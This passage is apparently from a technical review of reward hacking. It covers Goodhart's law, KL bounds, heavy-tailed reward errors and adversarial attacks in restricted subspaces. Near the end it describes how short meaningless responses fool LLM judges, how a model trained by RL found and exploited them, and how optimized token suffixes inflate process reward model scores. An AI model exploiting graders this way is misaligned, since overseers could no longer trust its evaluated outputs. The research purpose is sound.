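*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as developers average more reward models, the optimized model's true reward approaches what it would be if they averaged infinitely many, which would still leave any biases the reward models share. With $n$ reward models, this gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Removing steering parameters can help with shared biases only if the remaining parameters affect those biases less than they affect the true reward.

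### A linear model with a fixed error

The straight-line model of chance error also works for a systematic one. This version is an illustration built for this comparison, not a published result. Let $D$ be the number of adjustable parameters, $t$ the slope of the true reward and $e$ the slope of the error, which is now fixed. The optimizer sees only their sum:

$$h = t + e$$

The developers now choose $d$ directions at random, and the optimizer moves a distance $\rho$ within the subspace they span. Write $Qh$ for the part of $h$ that lies in that subspace. The step that raises the proxy most is $\rho\,Qh/\|Qh\|$, which gives

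$$\text{true gain} = \rho\,\frac{t\cdot Qh}{\|Qh\|}, \qquad \text{error gain} = \rho\,\frac{e\cdot Qh}{\|Qh\|}$$

On average, a random subspace keeps a share $d/D$ of any vector's squared length. Therefore $\|Qh\|$ is about $\sqrt{d/D}\,\|h\|$, while $t\cdot Qh$ is about $(d/D)\,t\cdot h$, and likewise for $e$. Substituting these gives

$$\text{true gain} \approx \rho\sqrt{\frac dD}\,\frac{t\cdot h}{\|h\|}, \qquad \text{error gain} \approx \rho\sqrt{\frac dD}\,\frac{e\cdot h}{\|h\|}$$

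The true gain and the exploitation shrink by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. With $d=100$ and $D=10{,}000$, each falls to a tenth of its size. As with chance error, moving ten times as far restores both. Adversarial attacks confined to a few random dimensions are one way to test this scaling.

The formulas describe averages, and individual subspaces vary more as $d$ falls. If $t$ and $e$ are perpendicular and equal in length, the ratio of error gain to true gain with 100 random directions is usually within about 20 percent of its average. With one random direction, the true reward has a one-in-four chance of falling from the first step. This is because the slopes of the proxy and the true reward are 45 degrees apart, so a random direction that raises the proxy has a 45/180 chance of lowering the true reward.

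### A cost that the reward model does not detect

Moving a model far from its starting point can also do damage that the reward model misses, such as a loss of fluency. Suppose this cost is $\tfrac12 k\rho^2$ in every direction. If $t$ and $e$ are perpendicular and both have length 1, the true reward changes by

$$\Delta R_{\text{true}} \approx \rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{2D}} - \frac12 k\rho^2$$

It peaks at a distance of $\frac1k\sqrt{d/2D}$, where its height is $d/(4kD)$. With $k=1$, the peak for the full control is at a distance of 0.71 and has a height of 0.25. For the 100 random directions, the peak is at a distance of 0.071 and has a height of 0.0025, a tenth of the distance and a hundredth of the height.

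Past the peak, the small control does worse. At a distance of 1, the true reward is 0.21 above its starting value with the full control and 0.43 below it with the small one. The proxy keeps rising in both cases. Unless something caps $\rho$, the true reward falls without limit, even for $d=1$.

To reach the same true gain of 0.002, the full control moves 0.003 and the small one moves 0.039. The gap between proxy and true gain is then 0.0020 for the full control and 0.0035 for the small one. A random restriction therefore increases exploitation in this model, because the optimizer has to move farther for the same true gain.

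### Choosing the directions

Developers who know something about $t$ and $e$ can do much better than chance. Suppose a subspace contains all of $t$ and only 1 percent of the squared length of $e$. Inside it, the slope of the proxy has length $\sqrt{1.01}$, so the true gain is $\rho/\sqrt{1.01}$, or about $0.995\rho$, and the error gain is $0.01\rho/\sqrt{1.01}$. The table compares this subspace with other choices and omits the undetected cost.

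| Directions open to the optimizer | True gain | Error gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $0.71\rho$ | $0.71\rho$ |
| 100 chosen at random | $0.07\rho$ | $0.07\rho$ |
| All of $t$ and 1 percent of $e$ | $0.995\rho$ | $0.01\rho$ |
| All of $e$ and 1 percent of $t$ | $0.01\rho$ | $0.995\rho$ |
| Only the direction of $h$ | $0.71\rho$ | $0.71\rho$ |
| The 9,999 perpendicular to $e$ | $\rho$ | 0 |

In the reverse case, with all of $e$ and 1 percent of $t$, almost all of the gain is exploitation. The proxy reward rises by $1.005\rho$ in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the good subspace from the bad one.

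The last two rows show that the choice of directions can matter more than their number. Removing only $h$ from 10,000 directions eliminates the exploitation, while removing the other 9,999 doesn't reduce it at all. A steering vector computed from the same biased preferences as the reward model may lie close to $h$. LoRA can also move toward $h$, because the optimizer trains its directions. Having few parameters therefore doesn't make either method behave like a random subspace.

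If a subspace keeps a share $a$ of the squared length of $t$ and a share $b$ of the squared length of $e$, and the kept parts of $t$ and $e$ are still perpendicular, each point of true gain comes with $b/a$ points of error. Training in trusted subspaces aims to make $b/a$ small, but a developer needs outside evidence to do that.

### Reaching the edge of what a policy can do

True reward can also start to fall without any undetected cost. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The paper describes a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the expected total reward. Both rewards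 are therefore exactly linear in these frequencies, although steering parameters usually affect the frequencies nonlinearly.

The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. An optimizer that follows the proxy first moves straight through the interior, where the true reward rises as long as the slopes of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart. When it reaches a face, it has to slide along it. In two dimensions, let $t=(1,0)$ and $e=(0,1)$, so the optimizer moves diagonally. Suppose it meets a wall that runs in the direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Each unit it moves along the wall raises the proxy by 0.2 and lowers the true reward by 0.6.

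Karwowski and colleagues found a rise followed by a fall in 19.3 percent of their experiments, which covered small grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones. They also derived a test for when a change is safe. Suppose the slopes of the proxy and the true reward are at most an angle $\theta$ apart. A change of policy cannot lower any true reward within that angle if, and only if,

$$\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\text{distance moved}} \ge \|h\|\sin\theta$$

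Restricting the step to a random subspace makes this test harder to pass. In the linear model, the best step in the subspace gains about $\sqrt{d/D}\,\|h\|$ per unit of distance. With 100 directions out of 10,000, the change passes only if $\theta$ is below 5.7 degrees, whereas with all directions available, the first step passes at any angle up to 90 degrees.

Passing the test also guarantees little. Both hand-picked subspaces in the table narrowly pass at 45 degrees. One of them passes even though 99 percent of its gain is error, because the true reward still rises slightly.

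Karwowski and colleagues turned the test into a stopping rule, which halts training when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls too low. The rule prevented every downturn in their experiments, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the achievable reward, depending on the environment. The rule limits how far the policy moves but leaves every parameter free to change.

### When a proxy cannot mislead any optimizer

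These results assume that the optimizer takes the steepest path. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe for every path. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

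Here $J$ is the expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other. A constant reward is unhackable with any other, but it gives an optimizer nothing to improve, so Skalse and colleagues call it trivial.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

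The first proxy also ranks some policies wrongly if the robot can clean each room with any probability. Cleaning only the attic, one time in ten, scores 0.1 on the proxy and has a true reward of 0.1. Cleaning only the kitchen, every time, scores 0 on the proxy but has a true reward of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy along with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. This again follows from linearity. If the slopes of two linear functions point in different directions, some direction raises one and lowers the other, and an open set allows small moves in every direction.

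The result still holds when we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, because those policies include an open set. It also holds under a KL budget if the starting model gives every token nonzero probability, because all sufficiently small changes to the model then fit within the budget.

The theorem does not apply to a steering control with few parameters, because the policies reachable with $d$ parameters form a thin sheet that contains no open set of the space of all policies. The same is true of a large language model with all its weights free. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion possible two-token contexts, each with about 100,000 next-token probabilities that could vary independently. A model with eight billion weights cannot set these million billion probabilities separately, so the theorem doesn't distinguish a steering vector from full fine-tuning.

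Escaping an impossibility result does not guarantee that a proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give an infinite set of policies without an open subset on which a useful unhackable proxy exists, and a similar set on which their attempt at a simpler proxy fails. With a one-parameter control, the proxy is unhackable if the true reward never falls as the proxy rises anywhere in the parameter's range. This condition fails if, for example, the parameter controls answer length, the proxy always favors longer answers, and the true reward peaks at 200 tokens.

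Capping that parameter at 200 tokens would make the pair unhackable. With two or more free parameters, a cap on distance is usually not enough, because some move within the cap still raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Limiting both the number of parameters and how far they can move can therefore give a guarantee that neither limit gives alone. But developers need to measure where the true reward peaks to set the cap.

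The result is more favorable for finite sets of policies. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, then for every true reward there is a non-trivial reward that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with respect to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before a pair switches order, its two policies tie, which unhackability permits.

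One 16-bit steering strength allows only 65,536 policies. Eight billion 16-bit weights also allow a finite number, so this theorem covers both. It shows that a suitable proxy exists, but the proxy that developers learned from comparisons may not be suitable. Even for the steering strength alone, that proxy would have to avoid reversing the order of any of the 2.1 billion pairs of policies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is strict. A reward for washing dishes is hackable against broader human values because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to stumble on a way to do that. Hackability means that a harmful path exists, but it does not measure how likely an optimizer is to take it.

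### The Goldilocks theorem

Limited optimization can be useful even when the proxy is crude. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes and ask how many bits of information about the true reward $r^*$ the proxy $\hat r$ must contain. They start from $V_0$, the best true reward a policy can expect without any information about the environment or what people want. An untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but harmless, so $V_0$ can be well above the true reward from competently pursuing the wrong goal.

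Their first theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment fully and maximizes the proxy without restraint. To reach a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

bits. $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. The number $v$ is slightly above the average true reward from maximizing an unrelated goal, and $p$ is the largest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $v=0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the requirement is 2.3 million bits. At one in a billion, it is 2.3 billion.

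The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. People's preferences don't fit this assumption. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes into clusters within which all outcomes have the same reward, but the rewards of different clusters are still independent.

The second result, which they name Goldilocks' law, limits the agent. Let $P_0$ choose evenly among the best uninformed policies. The limited agent instead uses the distribution $P$ that maximizes

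$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_P[\text{proxy reward}] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure, the reciprocal of the penalty weight $\tau$ in RLHF. Marklund and colleagues assume finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in their actual value. Then, for any positive limit on the proxy's information, however small, some proxy and some $\lambda>0$ give an expected true reward above $V_0$.

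A short calculation shows why. A slight pressure makes each policy more likely in proportion to its proxy reward, so the true reward changes by about

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_{P_0}(\text{proxy reward},\ \text{true reward})$$

averaged over environments and true rewards. If the proxy carries any useful information about which starting policies are better, this covariance can be positive, and a small enough $\lambda$ produces a gain before the proxy's other errors matter. The theorem establishes that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't identify the best $\lambda$ or show that any particular learned reward model will work.

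In this theorem, capability is limited only by the KL penalty, not by the number of parameters. The agent may put any probability on any policy. Marklund and colleagues mention keeping a model close to its pretrained version and stopping training early as practical equivalents.

In the linear model, restricting the optimizer to random directions causes more undetected cost than strengthening the KL penalty does for the same true gain. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the optimizer maximizes $\lambda\,h\cdot z-\tfrac12\|z\|^2$, where $z$ is its move. Restricting it to 100 random directions out of 10,000 cuts the true gain to about a hundredth and the distance to about a tenth. Lowering $\lambda$ by a factor of 100 with all directions free gives the same true gain but cuts the distance to a hundredth. Because the undetected cost grows with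 the square of the distance, it is 100 times smaller with the lower $\lambda$ than with the random restriction.

### How much reward a KL budget can buy

A KL limit also bounds exploitation directly, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, considers rewards whose spread under the starting model $\pi_0$ is no wider than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any other model $\pi$,

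$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r] \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Half a nat can raise the reward by at most one standard deviation, and 10 nats can raise it by at most 4.5. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so it applies whether one steering strength or eight billion weights are tuned.

The proof uses a standard inequality. For any positive number $s$,

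$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r] \le \frac1s\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{s(r-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r])}\big]\Big)$$

The condition on the spread of $r$ limits the logarithm to at most $s^2\sigma^2/2$, and choosing the best $s$ gives the square root. The same argument works with the error $\hat r-r^*$ in place of the reward. If the error has a spread of $\sigma_e$ under the starting model, optimization can raise the average error by at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, even if the error is entirely systematic.

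Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, for any distribution of rewards, the best possible model under a penalty $\tau$ gains $\tau$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For normally distributed rewards, this equals the square-root formula, so the limit is exact. A control with fewer parameters can match this gain only if it can produce the best model. Otherwise, it gains less proxy reward for the same KL divergence, and we can't tell from the formula whether the missing proxy reward was true reward or error.

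The effect of a rare reward error depends strongly on the penalty $\tau$. Suppose one output in a thousand receives five points too many, and all outputs otherwise score the same. Under the best model, the faulty output's share rises to 13 percent with $\tau=1$ and to 96 percent with $\tau=0.5$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the general formula, in which each output's error enters as $e^{(\hat r-r^*)/\tau}$. A one-parameter control could prevent this rise if none of its settings made the faulty output much more common. But if the parameter happened to set how often that output appears, the control could match the best model exactly.

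Answer length does not satisfy the normal-distribution condition. In the earlier example with a 1 percent chance of stopping after each token, very long answers are more common than a normal distribution allows. Mroueh gives a weaker bound for such cases, which adds a term proportional to the KL divergence. At 95 nats, the square-root term alone would limit the gain to about 1,400 tokens, but the one-parameter control gains 9,900, which is within the weaker bound of about 10,900. An optimizer can therefore gain much more per nat from a length bias than from a normally distributed error, though the gain is still limited.

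### Heavy-tailed errors

With heavy tails, no such limit exists. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-sx}$ for every positive $s$, for example as a negative power of $x$. The logarithm in the proof is then infinite for every positive $s$, so the proof no longer gives a bound.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the failure is real. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some models have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To build one, choose a high threshold $m$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/m$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average, at a cost of roughly

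$$\frac cm\,\log\frac{c/m}{\Pr(r>m)}$$

For a reward that exceeds $m$ with probability $m^{-3}$, let $c=10$ and $m=10{,}000$. The model then scores above 10,000 once in a thousand outputs, and the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. Raising $m$ to a million keeps the gain at 10 or more and lowers the divergence to 0.0003 nats. For a normally distributed reward, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.2 standard deviations. If the extreme scores come from error, the true reward stays close to its starting value.

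Once $m$ is fixed, this construction has one free number, the probability of a score above the threshold. One parameter is therefore enough for the construction if it controls that probability. A few randomly chosen directions would probably not single out such rare outputs, so limiting the number of parameters could offer protection that a KL limit does not. The theorem does not cover this case because it allows any model.

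Selecting the options with the highest scores leads to similar results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy and examines the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options. With normal distributions, this correlation weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative, and stricter selection makes the outcome worse.

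El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can be when the discrepancy has thick tails. If the overall correlation is $c$, selecting a share smaller than $\sqrt{c^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about the top 14 percent, or roughly best-of-7. Selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the discrepancy and the goal to depend on each other. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising under selection. The paper also constructs a case in which large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is low. If the density of the discrepancy falls as the cube of its size, requiring a score above 100 cuts the average goal from 1 to about 0.0001. If the density falls as the fifth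 power, the average drops to about 0.00000001. The lighter tail does more harm here because a discrepancy that large then requires an even lower goal, so the thickness of the tail alone doesn't determine the harm.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models from 2023 or earlier, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. For the larger model, scores on ordinary generated text were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1 percent of outputs would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases, and newer reward models could behave differently.

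In Kwa and colleagues' analysis, light-tailed error is safe only when it is independent of the true reward. Loosening the KL penalty then raises the true reward without limit, provided that reward is unbounded. The downturn that Gao and colleagues measured shows that real reward models do not behave this way. Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference to dependence between error and quality. For example, suppose that true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that only outputs with quality between −1 and 1 receive random errors, with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But as selection becomes stricter, nearly all the selected outputs come from this middle group, so their average quality cannot keep rising.

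Developers can remove the heavy tail by clipping the reward to a fixed range. If the error then lies between $-B$ and $B$, the optimizer can gain at most $B\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ from it, or $0.2B$ at 0.02 nats. This bound holds for any number of parameters, but clipping is a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would stop distinguishing large losses from catastrophic ones with a clipped reward.

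## Adversarial-example experiments with attacks confined to a few dimensions

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model misjudges it. In the standard case, changes too faint for people to notice cause an image classifier to mislabel a photograph. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2013, and they are probably the best-measured case of an optimizer exploiting the errors of a learned scorer.

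The classifier corresponds to a reward model, and the change to the image to a steering control. If the attacker may change the image only within a subspace $V$ of the full input space $X$, the dimension of $V$ corresponds to the control dimension. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change corresponds to the control size. The correct label corresponds to the true reward, except that it stays fixed, so every successful attack is pure exploitation. This relies on what *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) calls the proximity assumption, that a small enough change almost never alters what the image shows.

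### Attacks in random subspaces

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how an attack's success depends on the dimension of $V$, the subspace it is confined to. They attacked three classifiers: a small network for the handwritten digits of MNIST (784 input values per image), a ResNet9 for the small color photographs of CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) and a ResNet50 for ImageNet (150,528 values). For each image they drew a new random subspace, usually by picking at random which input values the attack could change.

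The attack was projected gradient descent. It starts from the original image, computes which small change within the subspace would most increase the classifier's error, and takes a step in that direction. If the total change exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attack scales it back. After 16 steps, Godfrey and colleagues checked whether the classifier gave the wrong label. They included images that it already got wrong, so the error rate on ImageNet is about 27 percent before any attack.

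Smaller subspaces made attacks less successful at the same $\varepsilon$, but success fell much only below about 10 percent of the dimensions. When Godfrey and colleagues rescaled $\varepsilon$ according to the size of the subspace, the curves for all subspaces nearly coincided:

$$\text{success} \approx g\!\left(\varepsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q}\right), \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

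Here $g$ is an increasing function that depends on the classifier, and $p$ specifies how the attacker measures size. With $p=2$, size is ordinary distance and the exponent is one half. With $p=\infty$, $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each input value and the exponent is 1.

An attack confined to 1 percent of the dimensions therefore needs ten times the $\varepsilon$ under the ordinary distance limit, because $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. The linear model in the previous section has the same square-root scaling, and Godfrey and colleagues credit Fawzi and colleagues with an earlier proof, from 2016. Under the limit on each value, the attack needs 100 times the $\varepsilon$, because each changed value contributes separately and only a hundredth as many values change.

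Such an increase may be impossible. If an unrestricted attack has to change each value by 2 percent of its range, the restricted attack would have to change each value by 200 percent. In that case, confining the attack to a few dimensions does protect the classifier, but only because the input values also have a limited range.

The formula has no threshold at 10 percent. When $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each value, attacking a tenth of the dimensions is like attacking all of them with a tenth of the $\varepsilon$. This reduction hardly matters if the original $\varepsilon$ was more than ten times larger than necessary. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites an attack on ImageNet classifiers that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values, about 1 percent of the total, and succeeded more than 98.6 percent of the time.

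The formula works less well with $p=1$, where $\varepsilon$ limits the total size of the changes. The best attack on a linear classifier then changes only the most sensitive value. The formula's exponent is zero, so the number of dimensions should not matter. Godfrey and colleagues found this roughly true on MNIST for large subspaces but not for very small ones, which seldom include a highly sensitive value.

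Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead varied the size of the whole input by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. They found that attacks became easier as the resolution increased, for both ordinary networks and networks designed to resist attack. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the way neural networks are built. Their result fits the idea that more free dimensions help an attacker, but the classifier also changed with the resolution, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions the attacker can change.

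### Attacks in chosen subspaces

Most practical attacks choose their subspace instead of drawing it at random. Dohmatob and colleagues show that the subspace's alignment with the classifier's gradients then matters more than its dimension. Let $\eta(x)$ be the direction in which a small change to the input $x$ alters the classifier's output fastest, scaled to length 1. The alignment of $V$ at $x$ is the length of the part of $\eta(x)$ that lies in $V$:

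$$\alpha(x) = \|\Pi_V\,\eta(x)\|$$

Where the classifier is nearly linear, an alignment of 0.1 means an attack within $V$ must be about ten times as large as an unrestricted one. The square-root scaling gives an alignment of about 0.026 for a random 100-dimensional subspace of ImageNet's 150,528-dimensional input space.

An attacker can do much better by computing the gradient directions for many inputs and keeping the $k$ directions along which they vary most. Let $s_k$ be the sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these gradient directions, which is at most 1. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the alignment is at least $\alpha$ for all but at most a fraction $(1-s_k)/(1-\alpha^2)$ of inputs. If $s_k=0.9$, at least about 87 percent of inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more. A random subspace would need a quarter of all dimensions to reach an alignment of 0.5, or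 about 37,600 dimensions for ImageNet.

They also prove a limit in the other direction, which is more useful for defense. If the alignment is at most $\tilde\alpha$ at every input, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ within $V$ can succeed only on inputs whose margin is at most $\tilde\alpha\varepsilon$. The margin is the classifier's output divided by the length of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary. With $\tilde\alpha=0.01$, the attack must be at least 100 times as large as the margin. But the proof requires the classifier's output to be a convex function of the input, which neural networks' outputs generally aren't. Without convexity, a direction that is harmless at the starting point can become harmful farther along.

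Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perpendicular directions can each be used to make a model misclassify a single image. For a fully connected network on MNIST, they found an average of 44 per image. At most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can each have an alignment of $\alpha$ with the same gradient, so 44 directions corresponds to an alignment of about 0.15 each. Each direction works because it contains part of the same gradient, so the 44 directions are not separate flaws.

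About 25 of the 44 directions also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, only 2 of 15 did. This is relevant to the proposal to average several reward models, because a second model that doesn't share the first one's errors can block most directions, but a single direction that still works is enough for an optimizer.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found more such directions in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the closest decision boundary, then for the closest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on. They stopped at 50 directions and found all 50 for every image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each added direction. A perturbation of length 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions fooled an ordinary network on every image.

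Training the classifier on adversarial examples reduced this vulnerability substantially. The retrained network classified 91 percent of unaltered images correctly. Perturbations of the same length, 0.5, lowered its accuracy to 65 percent along the closest direction but only to 87 percent along the tenth. Making the scorer more robust can therefore remove many exploitable directions without restricting the optimizer.

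Finding a good subspace can be hard. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) compares two ways to learn one from the gradients of 9,000 images. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the gradients vary most, gave a subspace of 9,024 dimensions in which the attack did about as well as a naive baseline. A neural network trained to compress the gradients nonlinearly did much better. Thousands of directions chosen by a reasonable method may help an attacker very little.

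### One perturbation for every image

The attacks described so far compute a new change for each image. A trained steering control has to use the same setting for every prompt, so a closer counterpart is a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a classifier on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images. They went through the images one at a time, and whenever the current perturbation failed to fool the classifier, they added the smallest change that would succeed, then shrank the total back to the permitted size.

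The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 10, on a scale that runs to about 250, and fooled six classifiers on 78 to 94 percent of 50,000 images not used in the search. These rates were within about two percentage points of those on the images used in the search, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted to particular images. They exploited errors that recur across images, so testing them on new images would not have revealed a problem. A reward model's bias toward long answers likewise recurs across prompts, so testing on new prompts would not reveal it either.

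Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared several perturbations on one of the classifiers, all with the same length, about 4 percent of a typical image's length. A random vector fooled the classifier on 10 percent of images. They then found the 100-dimensional subspace that best captured the directions from many images to their nearest decision boundaries. A random vector from this subspace fooled the classifier on 38 percent of new images, and the optimized universal perturbation fooled it on 85 percent. Both the choice of subspace and the choice of direction within it made a large difference.

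A universal perturbation has one free parameter for each input value in the image. Once the optimizer has found the perturbation's direction, a single strength parameter is enough to exploit the classifier. A developer who limits a control to one parameter therefore also has to check how the direction was chosen.

Dohmatob and colleagues also consider an idealized case in which the images of a class are spread evenly through a ball. With ImageNet's number of dimensions, even a random vector 4 percent as long as the ball's radius would then push nearly every image out of its class, compared with the 10 percent of images that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured. Real images are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the fraction of the input space that each class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution grows.

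Universal perturbations were also hard to defend against by retraining. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained one classifier on perturbed images, the success rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 94 to 76 percent. It rose to 80 percent after a second round, and further rounds brought no improvement. Developers who update a reward model after each exploit could face the same difficulty, although the networks in this experiment are now a decade old.

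### Control over a language model's activations

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, asked how much of a language model's output an attacker can determine by changing its internal activations. He optimized a change to the activations of the first few input tokens so that the model would continue with a randomly chosen sequence of tokens. He then recorded the longest sequence for which this worked half the time. Its length followed a simple rule:

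$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}$$

Here $a$ is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, $f$ is the fraction of each activation's entries that the attacker may change, and $n$ is the number of prompts that share the same change, each with its own target sequence. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the model. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, it was about 128, so controlling one token's 2,048 activation values was enough to determine about 128 output tokens. If the attacker controls only a random eighth of those values, or if eight prompts share the change, the rule gives about 16 tokens per prompt.

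Fort converted these figures into bits. One token's activations in Pythia-1.4B hold $2{,}048\times16=32{,}768$ bits, and 128 output tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 hold roughly 2,000. That is 16 bits of control for each bit of output. Across the Pythia models, the ratio ranged from about 15 to 25, and the highest value for any model was 49. Fort also tested replacing input tokens instead of changing activations. Token replacement was far weaker per token, but the two methods were within a factor of two per bit, which supports counting bits instead of parameters.

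The number of dimensions had a much more direct effect in Fort's experiments than in Godfrey and colleagues'. Fort set no explicit limit on the size of the perturbation, yet halving the number of free values halved the length of the sequence the attack could produce. The results differ because of the task. Fooling a classifier takes only one wrong label, which a larger perturbation in almost any direction can produce. Producing 128 specified tokens requires many separate decisions, and making the perturbation larger does not supply the information for them.

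Exploiting a reward model is usually closer to the first task. Picking the best of 1,024 outputs takes only 10 bits of information. If Fort's ratio of between 16 and 25 held for such a small task, 10 to 16 activation values could carry enough to specify that choice for one prompt.

### Attacks on reward models

Since 2025, researchers have run similar attacks on models that supply rewards. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines language models that compare an answer with a reference solution and return yes or no. Certain fixed, meaningless responses got a yes from many of these judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 4. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) puts the false positive rates as high as 80 to 90 percent. During reinforcement learning, a model found such responses on its own and ended up producing little else. These responses are the textual counterpart of a universal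 perturbation, and they have very short descriptions. A control that only chose among ten of them would need less than four bits.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of the number of controlled dimensions. It studies process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. The researchers first optimized a single vector in the model's embedding space, where each token has its own vector, and appended it to every flawed solution in a batch. This substantially raised the average score that a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model gave the batch.

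They then required the additions to be real tokens, optimized them on eight flawed solutions, and tested them on eight others. The table shows the average score on the second group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Shared tokens added | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.305 | 0.320 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.261 | 0.309 |
| 50 | 0.529 | 0.389 | 0.282 |
| 100 | 0.924 | 0.377 | 0.245 |

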